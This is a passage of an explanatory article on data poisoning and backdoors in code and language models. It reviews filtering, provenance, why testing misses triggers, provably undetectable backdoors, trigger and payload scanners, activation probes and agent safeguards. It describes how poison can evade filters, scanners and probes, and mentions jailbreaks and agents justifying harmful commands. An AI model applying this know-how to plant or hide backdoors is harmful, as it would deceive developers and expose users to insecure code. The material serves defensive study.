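Anthropic's summary of Souly and colleagues' work calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. Hu and colleagues are more pessimistic about filtering. They argue that filters must catch nearly all the poison because so little is enough for an attack, and that poison written as ordinary prose gives a filter little to detect. Javier Rando co-wrote both studies, and their claims are compatible. Anthropic is describing the order in which the two sides act,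 and it also calls for defences that work against a small, fixed number of poisoned samples.

A developer who keeps the training data has the advantage of acting after the attacker, because they can search the data again with better tools. In Yan and colleagues' test, GPT-5 mini detected most of the code that had been disguised to fool GPT-4, so a later search could find poison that an earlier one missed. But by then the model may already be in use. Finding the poison does not remove its effects from the model's weights, and retraining a large model is expensive.

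Attackers can reduce the defender's advantage. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run published filters on a poisoned document before posting it, which is easier when the developer uses an open pipeline than when the filters are secret. Attackers can also publish new material for the next crawl, so they are committed to their choices for only one training run. The defender has to search without knowing the trigger, the payload, or even whether there has been an attack.

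A filter can weaken an attack without the near-perfect recall that Hu and colleagues call for. Filtering with 90 percent recall would have matched their own tenfold cut in the amount of poison, after which the rare trigger almost never worked in their single run. The ordinary trigger, which was much more effective, might have survived the cut better. Eliminating an attack as large as the one in their main experiment, with about 500,000 poisoned documents, would require a nearly perfect filter. For current filters, the evidence supports their pessimism more than the idea that the defender has an advantage.

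Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, because no developer can guarantee clean data. Such a check could stop an agent from downloading a malicious program, but it would not stop a code model from suggesting a weak encryption setting, because the suggestion is only text and there is no action to check.

### Provenance and trusted sources

A developer can also decide which sources to trust before checking individual files for poison. Provenance records list each item's source, version and collection date. They are most useful after someone finds a malicious file, because the developer can then look for others from the same account or repository. The developer can also use them to identify which models were trained on the file.

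For code, these records often identify where the developer found a file rather than its original source. *Cracks in The Stack* looked for the earliest public copy of files that appear in more than one project. The recorded origin was a different project from the earliest copy's for 67 percent of these reused files in the full Stack v2 and 62 percent in the smaller version. These cases make up about 10 percent of all files in the full version and 7 percent in the smaller one. A copied file could therefore be attributed to a respectable project that did not write it.

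Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. Unlike a filter, this doesn't require the poison to look unusual. If source rules kept out 90 percent of the planted items and a filter caught 90 percent of the rest, only 250 of 25,000 would remain, as many as a single filter with 99 percent recall would leave. More could remain in practice, because an attacker who can get into a trusted source may also be better at writing poison that passes the filter.

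Deciding what to trust is difficult. When Lozhkov and colleagues found near-duplicate files, they preferred copies from repositories with more stars and forks, which are public signs of popularity. The December 2025 study of code transformations assumes that attackers can inflate these numbers. *Cracks in The Stack* suggests favouring files that people have revised, since unrevised code may also be unused. But a strict rule would discard the 58 percent of files in The Stack v2 that have never changed. An attacker could also revise a poisoned file a few times to make it look maintained.

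Trusted sources can be compromised too, as the PyTorch case showed. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend using three measures together: checking where the data came from, checking the dataset as a whole, and testing the finished model.

If a model writes malicious code after release, the developer can work backwards from that output. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents CodeTracer, a method that starts from a reported malicious completion and searches the fine-tuning data for the examples responsible for it. Unlike someone filtering data before training, the investigator knows which payload to look for. But somebody has to notice the malicious code first, and the developer must still have the data.

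## Why is a backdoor hard to find in a trained model?

Tests of a trained model reveal a backdoor only if they happen to include the trigger, and nobody can read the model's weights as a list of rules. Recent scanners found most of the backdoors in their own trials, but each relies on an assumption about the attack, such as the kind of payload or the form of the trigger.

### What testing can rule out

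Suppose that a company gives a code model 3,000 randomly chosen programming requests and finds nothing harmful in the answers. If the model's true failure rate on such requests is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. This chance falls to about 5 percent when p is 0.001:

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05

The company can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests of this kind.

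That conclusion is correct, but the model could still have a backdoor that works every time its trigger appears. Suppose it has the prankster's backdoor, and one request in 100,000 mentions a lighthouse. The chance that the 3,000 tests include such a request is only about 3 percent. The company would need about 300,000 tests to raise that chance to 95 percent. If the trigger is a string that nobody normally types, no realistic number of ordinary requests will reveal the backdoor.

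A low average failure rate also gives little assurance that a model is safe to use, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on a random sample of applications, but the supplier can then sell customers a service that slightly changes their applications so that the classifier always approves them.

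Testing every possible trigger would take too long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10^22 sequences of five tokens, and a computer that tested a million per second would need about a billion years. But an approximate trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested incomplete versions of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and the researchers saw no clear pattern by model size.

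A defender who knows which behaviour to look for can also search more efficiently. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents about 800 backdoored models built to test such searches. The backdoors made the models obey harmful requests, misjudge whether a request was safe, or write negatively about a subject. In one test, the researchers added each of about 24,000 single tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

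Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger on the list, so their test shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not whether a defender would think of trying it. Methods that used the model's gradients to build a prompt step by step never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training without any backdoor.

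Jailbreaks also cause false alarms. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random tokens changed the verdict, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was not evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false candidates by measuring how each one affected the link between the model's weights and its behaviour. But one of their backdoors responded to any discussion of a particular person instead of a special token, so a search through tokens could not find it unless the defender already suspected that person.

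Benchmark scores were only a weak sign of a backdoor. The average over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of a clean model's score, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers repeat common falsehoods, changed by up to 10 points, rising under some attacks and falling under others. Hughes and colleagues found this change by comparing each model with a version fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, which a user who downloads a checkpoint does not have.

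### Weights that nobody can read

A language model stores a condition such as "if the comment mentions a lighthouse" in the weights of its neurons, not in a line of code that someone could read. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes a new number to the next layer. Reading all the weights in a model with 7 billion of them, at one per second, would take about 220 years and reveal almost nothing, because a single weight contributes to many behaviours and most behaviours depend on a great many weights.

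Hughes and colleagues removed parts of their models to test how widely backdoors are spread within them. When they removed half of the attention heads, the units that relate tokens to one another, the success rate of a backdoor for harmful requests fell from about 21 to 10 percent. In a similar test, the success rate of a backdoor for negative answers fell from 46 to about 26 percent. Both times, the model also lost about a quarter of its score on a test of general knowledge, so this was a poor way to remove a backdoor. When they removed 90 percent of the parts, the knowledge score dropped to the level of guessing, yet the backdoor for negative answers succeeded 61 to 81 percent of the time.

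Researchers who know the trigger can sometimes find the parts of a model that produce the backdoor behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that are each active on relatively few inputs. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop the switch, and activating some of those could cause it without the trigger.

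The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison, and would face a long list of features without knowing which one was dangerous.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a dishonest trainer can produce a backdoored classifier that nobody else can distinguish from an honestly trained one in any reasonable time. The trainer also produces a secret key and can use it to slightly alter any input so that the classifier gives a different answer.

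To make this precise, let h be a classifier from honest training and h′ one with a backdoor. A detector D examines a classifier and answers "clean" or "backdoor". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient D, the difference

|P(D(h) = "backdoor") − P(D(h′) = "backdoor")|

is negligible. A detector that flagged 60 percent of the backdoored classifiers would therefore also flag almost exactly 60 percent of the honest ones. "Efficient" means that the detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power.

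The proofs differ in what the detector can examine and in which mathematical problem has to be hard.

| Classifiers covered | What the detector can examine | Problem that has to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only the answers to inputs of its choice | Forging a digital signature |
| Those using random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen waves | All the weights and the training data | Continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about high-dimensional grids |
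| Simple networks with one hidden layer and random weights | All the weights and the training data | Finding a hidden sparse pattern in noisy data |

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the first result, the classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A detector that can only submit inputs and observe the outputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The proof does not cover a detector with access to the weights, because inspecting them might reveal the signature check.

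In the other two results, the trainer uses the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient detector can distinguish the altered numbers from random ones, even with direct access to them.

All three guarantees depend on the underlying problems being hard, which nobody has proved. An efficient algorithm for one of these problems would break the guarantee that depends on it, but not necessarily the others. A faster algorithm that was still impractically slow would only force the trainer to use larger keys or networks. The signature result has the firmest basis, because secure signatures exist as long as some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

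If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a scanner that could certify every classifier from an untrusted supplier. It does not show that data poisoning is undetectable, and it leaves open how well a scanner can detect the attacks that strangers are able to carry out. Someone who publishes poisoned files controls neither the random numbers nor the design of the model, and code models are far more complex than the networks in the last two proofs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors from poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods such as spectral signatures can find traces of them.

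Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss protection that doesn't depend on detecting the backdoor. A supplier could prove mathematically that it trained the model exactly as agreed, using random numbers it did not choose. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also wouldn't help if the agreed training data contained poison, because training on that data as agreed would still produce a poisoned model.

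### Searching for the payload

A scanner can avoid guessing the trigger by looking for the payload instead. CodeScan (Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for code models, and it only needs to send prompts and read the answers. It relies on a poisoned model often writing the whole payload once given the first token, even without the trigger.

The defender chooses a type of weakness and collects 20 harmless, unfinished files that a model would normally continue with a secure line. CodeScan adds one token from a vocabulary to the end of each file and lets the model continue. It then compares the structure of the 20 continuations, ignoring details such as variable names. If many of them share a structure, another language model checks whether that code contains the weakness. If the code doesn't contain it, CodeScan moves on to the next token.

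Comparing structure rather than exact wording makes a large difference. An earlier scanner, BAIT, looks for continuations that repeat the same tokens. It recovered the right payload from only 36 of 84 poisoned models, even when given the first token. It also raised many false alarms because harmless code is often repetitive. For example, almost any program that starts listing the months will continue the same way.

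CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion parameters, which the paper reports as 100 percent recall. But in three of them, the code that CodeScan recovered was not the planted weakness. If those count as misses, the detection rate is about 96 percent. A scan took 58 minutes on average.

On 27 clean models, the average false positive rate was 7.4 percent. That may be acceptable to a company that checks a single model before adopting it. At that rate, a public hub that scanned 10,000 clean models would have to investigate about 740 false alarms. The true rate could be quite different because the sample was small.

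CodeScan's main limitation is that the defender has to name the weakness in advance. The main experiments covered three types of weakness, and a smaller test added two more. A model that passes is clean only of the weaknesses on the defender's list. For instance, CodeScan would pass the prankster's model, because the name "marmalade" is not a security flaw.

Yan and colleagues also looked for ways an attacker might avoid detection. They varied the poison rate, and CodeScan detected the attack at every rate they tried where it worked well. When they trained one model to write three different versions of the same weakness, CodeScan found two and missed the third, which the model seldom wrote even with the trigger. Finding one version is enough to reject a model, so the attacker would have gained little by using three.

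### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that tries to recover the trigger. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and will repeat some of them when given only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different sampling settings, extracts pieces of text that recur, and tests them as possible triggers.

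For each candidate x, the scanner calculates a score from three measurements, averaged over several ordinary prompts:

L(x) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · likelihood of the normal answer

A low score marks a candidate as a possible trigger. The attention term is low if the model largely ignores the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, as Bullwinkel and colleagues observed with real triggers. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it drops when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The last term is low if the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the terms. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates substantially changes what the model writes.

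The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters that had been backdoored through fine-tuning. It detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. In four of those five, it recovered much or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found an unrelated string that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

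The detector raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 programming requests, its false positive rate could still be as high as 21 percent, so showing that the rate is low would require testing many more clean models.

The scanner can search for triggers without any information about the payload, but its final check has to measure some kind of harm. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL to count vulnerabilities. The check could therefore miss a payload designed to evade CodeQL, like those of CodeBreaker, even if the scanner had found the right trigger.

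*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a trigger-reconstruction scanner, with 510 sampling settings, on 18 models that gave biased answers to certain tasks without any explicit trigger. The scanner flagged none of them because it searches for a trigger and they had none. Fragments of the biased material did appear in outputs from all 18, so a person reading those outputs might have become suspicious.

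The same scanner also recovered nothing from two models whose triggers worked every time. Their training counted only errors in the answers, not in the requests, so it did not reward writing the trigger. But with another backdoored model, the trigger appeared in 288 of the 510 outputs. How well this kind of scanner works therefore depends on a training choice that the defender may not know about.

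A trigger can also be a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 random outputs from the model, only one was related to that topic, and it would not have activated the backdoor. A score based on the model's internal activity ranked this output second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The ranking might give a patient investigator a clue, but it doesn't identify the trigger.

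Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who reach a commercial model only through an API can't run it. It may also have more trouble finding backdoors planted during pretraining, because a model could memorise a few hundred poisoned documents among billions much less strongly than poison in a small fine-tuning set. The experiments did not include models poisoned during pretraining.

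### Probes of internal activity

A probe watches the model while it works and tries to recognise the moment when a backdoor becomes active. It uses the list of numbers R(x) that describes the model's internal activity on an input x. In a simple version, the researcher averages R(x) over two contrasting sets of texts and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction w. The probe then gives each new input the score

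s(x) = w · R(x)

and raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried such probes on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes reached an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a random case in which the model was about to misbehave scored higher than a random normal case more than 99 percent of the time. Some probes used general pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger, so a defender could have built them without knowing the trigger.

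But a probe can't search for the trigger before release. It can detect the backdoor only when a triggered input arrives, and Bullwinkel and colleagues object that a defender usually has no such inputs for testing. A company could leave the probe running during normal use, but an AUROC above 99 percent doesn't guarantee few false alarms. If the threshold gave a false positive rate of 1 percent, an agent that took 5,000 steps a day would cause about 50 false alarms in that time.

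It is also unclear how well the result carries over to other backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the same signal might not appear in a different family of models, or when an attacker trains against a known probe. Hughes and colleagues found that the internal direction for a backdoor often did not match the direction for the behaviour it caused. For example, a probe for refusal might miss a backdoor that stops the model from refusing.

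Hiding a backdoor in this way can also make it less effective or damage the model. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoors with an extra penalty for changing the model's internal activity on clean prompts. Backdoors for negative answers still worked in most of the smaller models, with an average success rate of about 68 percent. Those for harmful requests mostly failed, and the largest model in the test, with 8 billion parameters, lost about half of its normal ability. The researchers did not test whether a detector would have missed these backdoors.

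Tests of backdoor detectors can be too easy. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that existing detectors lacked robustness and that their benchmarks had limitations. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. A detector's success rate on one set of artificial backdoors is therefore at best a rough guide to how well it will detect the next attack.

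### Comparison with the original weights

If an attacker has altered a known model, a defender can compare the altered version with the original. This works well against Microsoft's Lazarus technique, which changes fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec reports that such edits make large changes to a few groups of weights, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model. Without the original, detection is harder. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, reports that defences built by AI agents flagged 91.4 percent of the edited checkpoints, but also 9.7 percent of the clean ones.

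A defender can learn little about poisoned data by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a trusted model on 100,000 examples, of which 100 are malicious. Nearly all the weights will change, as they would have without the malicious examples. The defender can see that someone trained the model further, but not whether any of the training data was malicious.

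If the pretraining data was poisoned, the developer may have no clean version of the model to compare it with. The weights start out as random numbers, and every later checkpoint may already contain the effects of some poisoned files. To get a clean version, the developer would have to remove the poisoned files and train the model again, but a developer who could identify those files would have little need for the comparison.

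### Protecting users of a model that may have a backdoor

A company often has to decide whether to use a code model without being able to tell from its data or weights whether it has a backdoor. It can check the code the model writes and limit what an agent can do. These measures also help against prompt injection and ordinary mistakes, so they are easier to justify than a scanner for a backdoor that may not exist.

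Automatic scanning of generated code is the least demanding check. It takes computing time and the attention of whoever handles the false alarms. Static analysis would catch many of the standard weaknesses from the poisoning experiments, but not those that CodeBreaker disguised. A language model can recognise more of the disguised weaknesses, as GPT-5 mini did in Yan and colleagues' test. But every sample in that test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. A company choosing a model to review code would also need to know how often it flags safe code.

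If the same backdoored model writes and reviews the code, a trigger in the file could affect both steps, so it is better to use a different model for the review. Even an independent reviewer can miss a payload that looks harmless, as the guardrail models did with most of the scam addresses.

Human review can catch problems that no automatic rule describes, such as a change that has nothing to do with the task, but it is slow. If a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour and an agent writes 3,000 lines a day, checking everything takes ten hours a day. Companies will be tempted to review only code that handles passwords, payments or access, and a payload elsewhere will get through. Reviewers are also likely to miss insecure code that works normally and resembles the code around it.

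If reviewers find several suspicious outputs, software can help them work out what the outputs have in common. The FreqRank method, from *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (2025), ranks strings by how often they recur. It placed the malicious string among its top five candidates in about 98 percent of scenarios, and it can look for the trigger in the same way. However, someone first has to obtain outputs that contain the malicious string.

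*Limited permissions* reduce the damage an agent can do. An agent that can't read the company's passwords can't send them to an attacker, even if its weights contain a backdoor. Someone must decide which files and tools each task needs, and tasks will fail when the limits are too strict. The agent can still misuse whatever it is allowed to access. If its job is to update a customer database, a backdoor could make it change the wrong records.

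Pogorelec reports that Microsoft also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. Each request interrupts someone's work, and a person who approves dozens of routine commands a day may stop reading them carefully. A harmful command can also look routine, especially if the agent gives a plausible reason for it.

*Isolated execution* means running the agent's code in a sandbox, a restricted environment separate from the company's other systems. Microsoft recommends combining this with limits on outgoing network traffic, which would block many attempts to download a malicious program or send data to an unknown server. The company has to maintain the sandbox and a list of permitted services, and ordinary work such as installing a new package may require an exception. An attacker might still be able to use one of the permitted services.

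A sandbox also protects only against what happens inside it. Coding agents write software for people to run elsewhere, with real data and wider access. An insecure login page can pass its tests in the sandbox without harming anything, and an attacker can exploit it once it is online.
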